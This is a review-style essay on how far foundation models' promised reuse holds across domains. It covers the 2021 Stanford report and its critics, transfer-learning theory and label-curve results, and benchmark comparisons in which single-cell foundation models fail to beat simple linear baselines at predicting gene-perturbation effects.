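# Opportunities and risks of foundation models: how far the promise of broad reuse has held across domains

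## What the 2021 Stanford report claimed about reuse

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its makers train once on a large, varied body of data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. The name comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues' *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report that more than a hundred people at Stanford University wrote and published in August 2021. Its leading examples were BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words; GPT-3, an OpenAI model that writes text one word after another; and CLIP, also from OpenAI, which learns from images paired with text. The Stanford group expected the approach to extend far beyond words and pictures, and to help most in fields with few labelled data of their own, meaning examples that come with the right answer, such as an X-ray with a radiologist's diagnosis. Both claims were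 mostly forecasts in 2021.

### How one model comes to do many jobs

The Stanford report illustrates these steps with the example of mapping poverty in Malawi from satellite images. A model could learn to do this from images labelled with a figure for how poor the people in each place are. These figures are expensive to collect, and Malawi has fewer of them than Nigeria. Unlabelled satellite images, however, exist in huge numbers for the whole world.

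Pretraining comes first and uses the unlabelled pictures. The developer has no particular use in mind yet and sets the model a practice task whose answers are already in the data, a method called self-supervised learning. For text, a common task is to fill in a hidden word, as in *I like ___ sprouts*, and the model's guess can be checked against the full sentence. For a satellite picture, the developer could hide a patch of the image, or have the model predict something already on record about the same spot, such as its climate. Bommasani and colleagues described research in which this second kind of task made models more accurate in new places. Earlier pretraining had mostly relied on human labels, such as those in ImageNet, a large collection of annotated photographs used by vision researchers, and the cost of annotation limited its scale.

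Developers keep the internal description of each input that the model builds to make its guesses, rather than the guessed words or climate readings themselves. This description is a list of numbers called a representation or an embedding. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (Zhao and Ting, 2026) writes it as *h* = *f*(*x*), where an encoder *f* turns a raw observation *x* into a representation *h*. A good representation makes the quantities that matter for many tasks easy to extract and the rest less prominent, though it cannot add information missing from the observation. For the poverty map, roads, roofs and fields should ideally be easy to read off *h*, while haze and camera quirks should not.

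Adaptation fits the pretrained model to a task. The lightest common method is the linear probe. The agency leaves *f* unchanged and trains only a weighted sum on top of it, predicting the poverty level as *w*·*h* + *b*. If *h* contains 500 numbers, there are 500 weights and one constant to learn, for which a modest number of labelled Nigerian pictures may be enough. A predictor this simple can do little by itself, so a good score implies that the representation already contained the useful information. Linear probes are therefore also a way to test pretraining.

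Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train some or all of the pretrained weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on the Nigerian labels. This takes a lot of memory for very large models, so researchers have devised lighter versions, some of which perform as well as full fine-tuning while changing a thousandth as many weights. According to research that Bommasani and colleagues cited, training only the model's last layer can work better than full fine-tuning on image tasks when test conditions differ from training conditions. One explanation is that full fine-tuning distorts good features learned in pretraining.

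GPT-3 popularized a third method, in-context learning, in which the weights do not change. The user writes instructions or a few worked examples into the input, and the model continues from that text. Adaptation is called zero-shot if it uses no task-specific examples and few-shot if it uses only a handful.

An adapted model that does well on Nigerian villages outside its training set may not do well in Malawi. Zhao and Ting distinguish generalisation from transfer, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model generalises when it does well on new examples from the same source as its training data, such as more Nigerian villages. It transfers when it stays useful after something has changed, such as the task, the population or the instrument. Transfer is harder, and a high score in Nigeria is weak evidence that the model will transfer to Malawi. The Stanford group made the same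 point about hospitals and driving conditions, where new circumstances had caused large drops in accuracy even for the best models of the day.

### Why "foundation"

Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". The definition does not mention language or require a particular design. They acknowledged that neural networks, self-supervised learning and transfer learning, which applies what a model has learned on one task to another, had existed for decades. Scale had changed, which they attributed to faster hardware, far more training data, and the Transformer, a 2017 neural-network design that can make use of both.

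The Stanford group coined "foundation model" because existing terms did not fit. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described the technique but not the change in how people worked, and "language model" was too narrow. The group considered "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" more seriously because they convey that one model serves many tasks, but rejected them because they make the model sound finished. In the group's account, a foundation model is incomplete until somebody adapts it. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang later described the search in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The candidates included "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", and the centre held a tournament to choose among them.

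The group also meant the word "foundation" as a warning that anything built on a bad foundation is at risk, though many people took it as a claim of quality. They wrote that "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not". Liang, who directed the new centre, was blunter in an interview for Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021): "in fact, they are shaky foundations."

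### Emergence and homogenization

In the Stanford report, Bommasani and colleagues used "emergence" to mean that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in, and "homogenization" to mean that many applications rely on the same few methods or models. They described the history of AI as an increase in both. In 1990s machine learning, the way to do a task emerged from examples, and one generic algorithm could serve many applications. After about 2010, deep learning let the features emerge too, so engineers no longer had to design by hand what a program should look for in an image, and the same network design was used for many applications. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge, and applications share the trained model itself. GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could learn in context, which nobody had trained it to do or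 expected.

The report cited language research as a field where broad reuse had already happened. Before 2019, self-supervised language modelling was one specialty among several. After BERT, it became the basis for work across the field, and almost all of the best systems were adaptations of BERT or a few similar models. Improvements and flaws in these base models could therefore reach the whole field at once.

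In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Jacob Steinhardt accepted both themes, emergence and homogenization, but argued that the group had not taken them far enough. He defined emergence differently, as a change in kind that results from a change in amount, as when a small rise in temperature melts ice. One of his examples was GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared after a thirtyfold increase in model size. Nearly everything a neural network does is emergent under the Stanford definition, whereas Steinhardt's includes a new ability only if it comes from increasing some quantity, such as model size or training time. He wrote that such abilities often appear abruptly but need not. He added that homogenization creates inertia, because when many systems depend on one base, replacing it is slow even after people find a flaw in it.

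### A general recipe, with a caveat about data

The Stanford group used language to explain foundation models because the models had taken shape there first, but they presented the approach as a general way of building AI. They noted that researchers were already applying similar Transformer models to images, speech, tables, protein sequences, organic molecules and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training often used for robots and games. Their chapter on medicine mentioned protein models that predict which viral mutations will escape a vaccine, and an experiment that adapted a Transformer trained on ordinary text to predict protein folds. They did not cover the natural sciences, finance or agriculture, but judged these fields just as likely to be affected as the ones they did cover.

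That list mostly documents the spread of one design, which is weaker evidence than the spread of successful reuse. Zhao and Ting argue that combining a large Transformer, a self-supervised task and a big dataset is not enough to produce a foundation model; the representation has to transfer, and someone has to show that it does. Their standard is stricter than the 2021 definition, which requires only that people can adapt the model to many tasks. It is also more useful for judging whether the promise of broad reuse has held, because almost any network can be trained further.

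The group predicted "enormous gains for many domains where task-specific data is quite limited" because expert labels are expensive. Anyone who reads English can label a sentence as cheerful or gloomy, but labelling an MRI scan takes a medical expert, and labelling a contract takes a lawyer who may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. If a model does most of its learning from free data during pretraining, they argued, the expert has to label only a few examples.

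This works when labels are scarce but raw data are not, as in medicine and law. Other fields are short of both. The group noted that many of the data streams available in education are too small to train a foundation model, so the hope rested on material from elsewhere, such as the internet. Robotics was harder still, and the group concluded that existing foundation models "will not suffice" for a robot that has to cook in a kitchen it has never seen. Robot data were neither plentiful nor varied enough, and researchers had not agreed on whether to collect demonstrations by people, videos of humans at work, or the robot's own experience. The group's forecast for robots therefore depended on someone finding the data.

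### The first objections

Critics responded within weeks, several of them at a workshop that the Stanford centre held that August. The computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) wrote that he liked the idea of training big generic models and then fine-tuning them, and recalled that his own group had done it in 2014, pretraining a model on ImageNet before teaching it to find objects in pictures. But he rejected the suggestion that such models could be the foundation of AI research as a whole. He held that intelligence grows out of acting and perceiving in a physical world, which language models do not do. He also thought, after forty years in the field, that researchers over-invest in whatever approach is currently winning.

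Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, objected on similar grounds and at greater length. They argued that programmers can build on an operating system because it works almost every time, and that a model that fails erratically should not be called a foundation. Much of their evidence was a list of GPT-3's mistakes, and it is now dated. They described foundation models as "lousy at arithmetic" with no natural way to interface with databases, but language models have since gained both abilities.

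Other parts of their critique have lasted better. Marcus and Davis observed that many of AI's best-known successes up to then, such as the Go program AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus, relied on techniques highly specialised to one narrow task. They faulted the Stanford group for not discussing how existing knowledge of a domain might help in building systems for it, and for repeatedly naming future uses, from surgical robots to legal briefs, without explaining how the models would achieve them. Anyone who proposes a foundation model for weather or proteins has to answer these objections, because those fields already have specialised methods and a great deal of theory.

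The statistician and computer scientist Judea Pearl asked, in a tweet that Marcus and Davis quoted, what "scientific principle" would let foundation models escape the known limits of learning from data alone. The Stanford group had no full answer and acknowledged that existing theory could not explain why training on one task and dataset should lead to good results on a different task with different data. Language may be an unusually favourable case. The linguist Emily Bender objected, Tech Brew reported, that the workshop assumed people would use these models, and she wanted to know whether "don't" was a possible answer.

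Bommasani and Liang replied in October in the Stanford HAI post. They explained that they had deliberately chosen "foundation" over "foundational" and that they "neither claim nor believe" that these models alone are the foundation of AI. They answered Malik that foundation models are a wider class than language models and can learn from images, video and other sensory data. Their examples were CLIP and also MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. They accepted that the current path was not inevitable and that other lines of research should continue.

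The reply dropped the most ambitious reading of the name "foundation model", which Malik had half suspected nobody at Stanford meant. That left the smaller, more practical claim that one broadly trained model is a good starting point for many tasks in many fields, and even Malik accepted a version of it. Blodgett and Madaio (2021), in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, correctly noted that the new name described kinds of model that already existed, but this does not settle whether those models are worth reusing.

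### Four claims that can fail separately

The Stanford report's promise of reuse combines several claims that experiments can test separately. The broadest is that one model serves many tasks. To test it, researchers adapt a single pretrained model to a range of tasks. On each task, they compare it with either a baseline, which is a simpler method the model must beat to justify the extra resources it uses, or a specialist model built for that task alone. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a good score may owe as much to clever adaptation as to the underlying model, and that a fair comparison must account for all the data used in adaptation, including any used to choose the method.

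The report also claimed that pretraining reduces the number of labeled examples a task needs. In 2021 the evidence came largely from language. One experiment the report cited found that a well-tuned prompt was worth about 100 training examples. Zhao and Ting expect a pretrained model to start well ahead when there are few labels, then lose its lead as labels accumulate, until a model trained from scratch catches up. If they are right, a comparison at a single dataset size can make pretraining look indispensable or pointless depending on the size, so a good study will test several sizes.

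The report also claimed that a pretrained model keeps working when conditions change, as in the step from Nigeria to Malawi. Bommasani and colleagues cited CLIP, which matched an ordinary image classifier at 76% on ImageNet's standard test but scored 35 percentage points higher on a version made up of sketches. Pretraining had also helped with real changes of region in satellite images. Yet CLIP, used zero-shot, did badly on satellite images, and pretraining on ImageNet had done little to improve large models' results on medical scans. The group concluded that foundation models were not a cure-all. They did not expect the models to fully handle change over time or spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

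The claim with the least evidence in 2021 was that the pretraining recipe works on other kinds of data. Even within language and vision, there were signs that broader pretraining is not always better. A model pretrained only on legal documents beat BERT, which was trained on far more varied text, at classifying and tagging legal texts. A model pretrained on a collection of wildlife photographs did better on later tasks than one pretrained on the same collection plus 750,000 other images. Bommasani and colleagues discussed these cases as negative transfer, which strictly means that pretraining leaves results worse than no pretraining at all. The examples show only that narrow pretraining can beat broad, but that may matter just as much to a scientist choosing between a general model and one for their own field. Five years later, Zhao and Ting still judge robust transfer to be uncommon outside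 language, even in vision and the physical sciences. They are astronomers who read the literature cautiously and looked most closely at their own field.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A model might reduce the need for labeled data in Nigeria but fail in Malawi, or handle twenty tasks but perform worse than a specialized model on each.

Bommasani and colleagues also warned of the risk that every adapted model inherits the defects of its base, which they compared to a faulty part used in many makes of car. Suppose the model behind the poverty map had learned to take metal roofs as a sign of wealth. Every agency that adapted it could then misjudge the same villages, and no agency would find the error by checking its map against the others. The group worried most about decisions on individuals, because a person wrongly rejected by one system might be rejected by every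 other system that shares its base. In 2021 this was an inference from how the models are built, with some support from vision research, where models trained on ImageNet often make the same mistake of recognising a cow by the green grass behind it. Only records from the field can show how often adapted models fail together in actual use. The group thought the outcome could be changed, since developers can broaden the training data and the people who adapt a model can correct for a flaw they know about, though each of them would have to do so separately.

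## Theory: when training on one task should help with another

Judea Pearl asked what scientific principle could let a pretrained model escape the known limits of learning from data. The question has a partial answer, much of which is older than the question. The limits still apply, but pretraining moves the part of the learning that needs the most data to where data are plentiful. In several simplified settings, statisticians have proved how much this can reduce the number of labels needed. They have also proved that it can increase that number.

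### Paying for the representation once

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) studies a group of tasks that share a structure, in which the right answer for task *j* on input *x* is *f*ⱼ(*h*(*x*)). Every task uses the same encoder *h*, which produces the representation, and has its own small predictor *f*ⱼ. For satellite pictures, *h* might detect roofs, roads and fields, while one *f* combines them to estimate poverty and another combines them to estimate crop yield. The learner first fits *h* and the small predictors together on the pretraining tasks, then freezes *h* and fits only a new *f* for the new task.

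Suppose there are *t* pretraining tasks with *n* labelled examples each, and *m* labelled examples of the new task. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that the error on the new task, above the unavoidable minimum, is at most of the order of

(1/ν) · √[ (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ] + √[ C(F) / m ]

C(H) measures how complicated the representation is to learn, which for simple models is roughly the number of adjustable quantities in it. C(F) is the same measure for one small predictor. ν (nu) is task diversity, the extent to which the pretraining tasks together use every part of the representation. The term before the plus sign is the error from an imperfect representation. All *n·t* pretraining examples help to reduce it, and dividing by ν makes it larger when the tasks are too alike. The term after the plus sign is the error from learning the new predictor, which only the *m* new labels reduce.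 Learning the new task alone would give an error of about √[(C(H) + C(F))/m], because the representation would also have to be learned from those *m* labels.

A yes-or-no task might have 1,000 input features but only 10 directions that matter, where a direction is a weighted sum of features. With *m* labels and no pretraining, the bound is about √(1,000/*m*). With a good representation it is about √(10/*m*), so reaching a given error takes about a hundredth as many labels. For an error of 0.1, leaving out constants, the number of labels falls from 100,000 to 1,000. The ratio is useful, but the counts are too rough for planning a labelling budget because one step of the proof carries a constant of 4,096.

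The other 99% of the work happens in pretraining. In this example *h* is a grid of 1,000 by 10 numbers, so there are 10,000 numbers to learn. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (2020) gives a sharper rate for linear models, *dk*/(*n*₁*T*) + *k*/*n*₂, with *d* features, *k* shared directions, *T* pretraining tasks of *n*₁ examples each, and *n*₂ new labels. With 100 pretraining tasks of 10,000 examples each, the first term is 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01, and the second term is also 0.01 with 1,000 new labels. Gathering a million pretraining examples is worthwhile if they are cheap or if many later tasks share the cost, which is the economic case for foundation models. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) shows that, even when the linear model is not exactly right, a sufficiently accurate representation lets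 a new task get by with a sample that is large only compared with the number of shared directions.

Task diversity is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose the pretraining tasks use only seven of the ten directions. Their labels contain no information about the other three, so training may discard those directions, and a new task that depends on them gets no help. More examples of the same tasks will not fix this. In the linear case, the tasks' weights must span all ten dimensions, which takes at least ten tasks that are not near-copies of one another. For example, a satellite model trained to predict the local climate is more likely to learn about vegetation than about roofs.

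This theorem assumes that the pretraining tasks have labels, whereas most foundation models are pretrained largely on unlabelled data. One way to bridge this gap is to treat each word that a language model might have to fill in as its own small task, so that a large vocabulary supplies tens of thousands of tasks, but the theorem does not cover this interpretation. Newer proofs deal with pretraining on unlabelled data directly. According to the review in *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (2026), they show that such data can reduce the number of labels needed later when pretraining recovers features that the later task can reuse, which is close to a looser form of the diversity condition.

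### When the data change

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that every task draws its inputs from the same distribution. An agency that adapts a model in Nigeria and uses it in Malawi breaks that assumption. For this case there is an older result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered a classifier *c* that learns from a source domain S and then has to work in a target domain T, and proved that

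error in T ≤ error in S + ½·d(S, T) + λ

plus an allowance for estimating d from a limited sample. The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs look to the kind of classifier in use. Estimating it takes no labels: one trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and if it does badly, the domains are close. The Greek letter λ (lambda) is the combined error, over both domains, of the best single classifier for the two. If metal roofs go with wealth in Nigeria but with poverty in Malawi, and the pictures offer no better clue, then no single rule works in both countries. In that case λ is large however similar the pictures look.

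The bound is an upper limit on target error. When d and λ are small, training on the source must carry over to the target. When either is large, the bound allows negative transfer but does not prove that it will occur.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to mix a large source dataset with a few target labels. Error due to a small sample shrinks as target labels accumulate, but the bias from a mismatched source does not, so at some point the source data can only do harm. Their bound puts that point at about 3,130 target labels for a classifier with 1,600 features and a divergence similar to that in their own data. Beyond it, the best policy under the bound is to ignore the source data, even if the supply is infinite.

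The test case was classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Clothing was the target, and other products, such as books and DVDs, were the sources. Sources further from clothing gave higher error, and with enough clothing reviews it was best to train on those alone. The bound correctly predicted the shape of the error curves but not their values. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was more than one half, so the bound could not guarantee that the classifier would do better than random guessing.

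In *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) proved that negative transfer occurs in a particular two-layer network whose inputs each contain a patch of signal and a patch of noise. Part of the signal is common to the old and new tasks, and part is specific to each. The researchers copy some of the trained weights into a new network, set the rest at random, and train it on the new task. If the common signal is strong, copying helps, and it helps more when the old task had more data and less noise. If the common signal is very weak, copying can leave the new network worse than one trained from scratch. The old network learned its own task well, so its weights are large, and in the new task they amplify the noise and do little for the common signal. Success on the pretraining task is therefore poor evidence that a model will be a good starting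 point for another task.

### The label curve

Zhao and Ting expect a pretrained model to start ahead and then lose its lead, which follows from the first bound. New labels cannot reduce the error caused by flaws in a frozen representation, whereas a model trained from scratch keeps improving as labels arrive. Full fine-tuning can correct some of these flaws, but it needs labels to do so.

The best-known measurement of this curve predates foundation models. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained a network to find and outline objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. One version started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. They scored both by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

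| COCO training images | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining nearly tripled the score at 1,000 images and made no difference from 10,000 upwards. On the smaller sets, the comparison somewhat favoured pretraining, because He and colleagues chose training settings that suited the pretrained model and used the same ones for the model trained from scratch. When they tuned the settings for the model trained from scratch at 1,000 images, its score rose to 5.4, still far below the pretrained model's.

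The model from scratch needed much longer training, 220,000 steps compared with 60,000 when both had 10,000 images, so later studies that give both models the same short schedule will make pretraining look better than it is. The number of images the model from scratch needs to catch up also varies between datasets. On PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, it had about 15,000 images and still scored 77.6, compared with 82.7 for the pretrained model. He and colleagues suspected that this was because each picture contained fewer objects to learn from. They also found that pretraining helped less on tasks that require locating objects precisely, which ImageNet's labels do not teach because they only name objects.

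Recent theory reproduces the curve and shows how it can cross. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, solved a simplified case exactly. The old task and the new one are each a weighted sum of the same *D* features, and a number α, which is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones, gives the similarity of the weights. After pretraining on unlimited data, the learner freezes the features and fits a predictor with ν₂·*D* labels, where ν₂ is simply the number of labels per feature. Without pretraining, the remaining error is 1 − ν₂. With it, their formula simplifies to

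(1 − ν₂) · [ 1 − α²·(1 − 1/(1 + χν₂)²) ]

where χ (chi) is how strongly pretraining reshaped the features. Take 1,000 features, α = 0.9 and χ = 10. With 100 labels, pretraining cuts the error from 0.90 to 0.35. With 900 labels, it cuts it from 0.10 to 0.02. The absolute gain has shrunk from 0.55 to 0.08, even though as a ratio the advantage has grown, so it is worth checking which of the two a study reports.

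In this formula pretraining never hurts, since an unrelated old task (α = 0) leaves the error unchanged. Pretraining can hurt when its data are scarce, because the features then fit chance patterns in a small sample. It can also hurt when it is so intense that the representation collapses onto the old task's single direction. The error then stays at 1 − α², or 0.19 in the example, however many labels are added, and a model trained from scratch does better beyond 810 labels. Lauditi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations outside the simplified case. Pretraining on 10,000 small photographs from two categories reduced the error of a model then trained on 200 photographs from two other categories. But pretraining on a complicated polynomial did not help with learning a simple one, even though the two depended on nearly the same direction in the data.

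These results do not explain why larger pretrained models tend to need fewer labels. In the standard bounds, more pretraining data reduce the error from the representation but do not change how fast new labels reduce the remaining error. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) offer an explanation in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*. They model adaptation as fitting a small extra function, an adapter, between two parts of the pretrained model. If a simpler adapter is enough as pretraining grows, fewer labels are needed. In their experiments with image networks, and with language models extended to handle images, larger pretrained models did work with shallower adapters. But the proof assumes that a simpler adapter is enough, and whether this holds in fields such as cell biology or astronomy has to be tested.

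### Why language may be a special case

Text suits these conditions unusually well. There is an enormous amount of it, which reduces the error from learning the representation. It also covers diverse tasks, because people write down tasks together with their answers. The web contains sentences beside their translations, questions followed by replies, articles with summaries, and code with comments that explain it. A model that learns to continue such text is therefore trained to translate and summarise, even though no one set those tasks. Users can later request these tasks in text too, so their inputs resemble the training data, and the divergence in Ben-David's bound is probably modest.

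Language also divides naturally into words or parts of words. Zhao and Ting point out that a Transformer reads a sequence of such discrete pieces, while a star's spectrum is continuous and has no obvious place to cut. Astronomers split the spectrum into patches or have a network learn a codebook, and either may lose some of the Transformer's advantage. When a model is pretrained to reconstruct a hidden stretch of spectrum, most of its score comes from the bright, smooth background, but the chemical information is in a few faint lines. The model can therefore do well at pretraining and capture little of what astronomers need. The amount of data is also limited by the sky and the number of telescopes.

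To get around this, some developers of models for tables train them on huge numbers of synthetic tables, which amounts to approximate Bayesian inference over the kinds of table they thought to generate. Even good prediction may not bring the understanding that people hope will transfer. Zhao and Ting note that a sequence model can predict orbits without recovering Newton's laws.

Biology has a case on each side. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, contrast protein sequences with gene-expression counts, the number of RNA copies of each gene detected in a cell. A protein sequence is a string of discrete letters that researchers can read accurately. By Anfinsen's principle, it contains almost all the information that determines the protein's three-dimensional shape. Evolution and physics constrain which strings occur,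 so a model that learns to fill in a missing letter has to learn something about shape.

Gene-expression counts are sparse and noisy. Many genes that are active in a cell register as zero, and the counts also vary with the laboratory batch. What a cell is also depends on signals from its neighbours, its surroundings, and what happens to the RNA after transcription, none of which the counts fully record. In terms of the theory, a better *h* cannot supply information that is missing from *x*. Souza and Mehta favour simpler methods and have published one, so they are not neutral, but the argument does not depend on their preference. It gives a reason to expect protein models to do better than cell models, but it does not show how well either will do on a given task. For proteins, the argument is stronger for shape than for behaviour that depends on the rest of the cell.

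### What the theory cannot show

To apply any of these results, somebody has to know whether its assumptions hold, and in a real field almost nobody does. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a shared representation exists and that the learner's class of models contains it. Their diversity term depends on that true representation, which the learner is still trying to find. Lauditi and colleagues' exact formulas require features that are statistically alike and independent, which those of spectra and genomes are not. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that estimating λ takes good target labels, and anyone who had enough of them would not need transfer. They set λ aside for the reviews because words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a coat.

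*Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) uses a version of Ben-David's bound to justify reusing a model, pretrained on household surveys from many countries, in a new country. The proof requires the divergence between the survey populations to be small. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that the link between nutrition, stimulation and a child's development rests on shared human biology. That is a sensible reason to think λ is small, because it concerns the link between inputs and outcomes. The divergence, however, measures how much the inputs themselves differ, and the paper acknowledges in the same passage that survey populations differ from country to country. The model may well transfer, but the theorem adds little to the case for it.

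The theory is more useful for identifying what to check, including when a model disappoints, than for predicting results. The input must contain the answer; if it does not, every method will stop improving at about the same score. During pretraining, the model must have learned the features that the new task needs. Otherwise a specialist model, or even a simple baseline, can do better when labels are few, where pretraining should help most. The inputs and the meaning of the labels must not shift too much between pretraining and use. Finally, labels must be scarce enough that needing fewer of them matters.

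## Controlled comparisons: cell models against simple baselines

Cell biology is a good field in which to check these conditions because unlabelled data are plentiful, experiments are expensive, and several groups have closely followed the method used to build language models. The usual check is a controlled comparison, in which researchers give a foundation model and a simpler method the same training data, hold back the same test cases from both, and score both with the same measure. The results apply only to the tasks, measure and released version of each model that the researchers chose, and much of the debate over cell models concerns those choices.

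### How the models learn from cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing produces a table of gene-expression counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, often tens of thousands of columns. Public databases hold data on more than 100 million cells, according to a review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*. Sequencing detects more molecules in some cells than in others, so analysts usually divide each count by a scaling factor for its cell and take the logarithm. Many then run principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the gene columns with about 50 weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible.

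The cell foundation models treat a cell as a sentence and its genes as words. But genes are expressed in different amounts and have no natural order, so each model needs a way to encode a cell. scGPT sorts the expression counts into bins and uses one vector for the gene and another for its bin. Geneformer lists a cell's genes from most to least active, after scaling down those that are highly active in nearly every cell. UCE represents each gene by the embedding of its protein from a protein language model.

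Most of these models then learn by estimating a hidden share of each cell's genes, perhaps 10% to 30%, from the rest. scFoundation was also trained to recover the original counts from reduced ones. TranscriptFormer learns to predict genes one after another in a random order, which is much the same task. The models typically train on tens of millions of cells. scGPT has 50 million weights, compared with one or two million in scVI, an older neural network that analysts usually train on their own data. Souza and Mehta point out that training TranscriptFormer took more than 100 million cells and 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

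The hope is that a model must learn which genes work together to fill such gaps well. Geneformer's developers wrote that it had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics".

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

The most ambitious use of these models is to predict an experiment's results before anyone runs it. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down in many cells, then sequence the cells to see how the other genes responded. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, so nobody can test every combination.

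Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven models on this task. Two of the five foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, had been presented as able to predict perturbation effects. Geneformer, scBERT and UCE were built for other purposes, so the researchers added a linear layer that maps their embeddings to gene expression. The other two models, GEARS and CPA, use deep learning but were not pretrained on large atlases of cells from many tissues.

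One test used 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes that biologists had turned up in K562 cells, a laboratory line from a human leukaemia. The models trained on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. Their "no change" baseline predicts that a cell with two altered genes looks like an unaltered control cell. Their "additive" baseline adds the two separate effects together on the logarithmic scale:

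prediction = (A alone) + (B alone) − (control)

Suppose another gene has a value of 2.0 in control cells, 3.0 when biologists turn up gene A, and 2.5 when they turn up gene B. The separate effects are 1.0 and 0.5, and the prediction for turning up both genes is 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5.

All seven models had substantially higher error than the additive baseline, a sum that has nothing to fit and uses no data on gene pairs. The researchers measured error as the distance between predicted and observed values over the 1,000 most active genes, and other measures and sets of genes gave the same overall result.

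Biologists are often most interested in pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum of the two single effects. If the observed value in the example is 3.2, the pair has raised the gene's expression by 1.2 instead of the expected 1.5. This is a "buffering" interaction, provided the shortfall is too large to be noise. A value well above 3.5 would be "synergistic", and one below 2.0 would be "opposite", because expression would have moved in the opposite direction to both single effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a responding gene. About 2.3% of all values were buffering, 0.6% were synergistic, and none were opposite.

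The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, so predicting them was the deep models' best chance to outperform the simple baselines. None of them found interactions better than the "no change" baseline did. That baseline can compete because its predictions fall short of the additive sum where two strong effects should add up, and buffering appears in those same cases. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted it correctly. Three of the models, scGPT, UCE and scBERT, gave most genes the same predicted value whichever pair the biologists had altered.

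Another test asked for the effect of altering a gene that was absent from the perturbations in the training data. GEARS extrapolates from a database of gene functions, while the foundation models are supposed to draw on relationships between genes that they learned in pretraining. The "mean" baseline gives the same answer every time, the average expression across the training perturbations. The researchers also fitted a linear model,

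Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

Here Y is the table of expression values, with a row for each responding gene and a column for each perturbation, and b holds the training means. G describes each responding gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, and W is a ten-by-ten grid of weights that links the two. On three datasets, no deep model consistently beat either the mean or the linear model. scGPT's developers had reported that it beat a linear model, but that linear model appears to predict "no change" for any unseen gene.

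### What pretraining contributed

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used the linear model to test pretraining separately from the rest of each network, because G and P can come from any source. With gene vectors from scGPT or scFoundation in place of G, the linear model beat the mean. With vectors from scGPT or GEARS, it did at least as well as those models did with their own prediction layers. But the linear model with these vectors did not consistently beat the same model with vectors computed from the training data alone.

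Only a linear model whose P came from a different perturbation experiment consistently beat all the other approaches. The researchers used data from K562 cells to help predict responses in RPE1, another human cell line, and vice versa. They concluded that pretraining on atlases gave only a small benefit over random embeddings, but pretraining on perturbation data improved the predictions.

This fits the condition on task diversity in the theory of transfer. A model trained to fill gaps in a cell atlas learns which genes rise and fall together in unperturbed cells. It does not necessarily learn what happens when an experimenter suppresses one of those genes, since two genes can move together because a third controls both. Perturbation data record the effects of such interventions directly, and much of that knowledge carries over between cell lines. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned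 Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compared eleven methods, including scGPT, using three cell lines for training and K562 for testing. Averaging each perturbation's effects across the three training lines gave the highest correlation with the observed changes.

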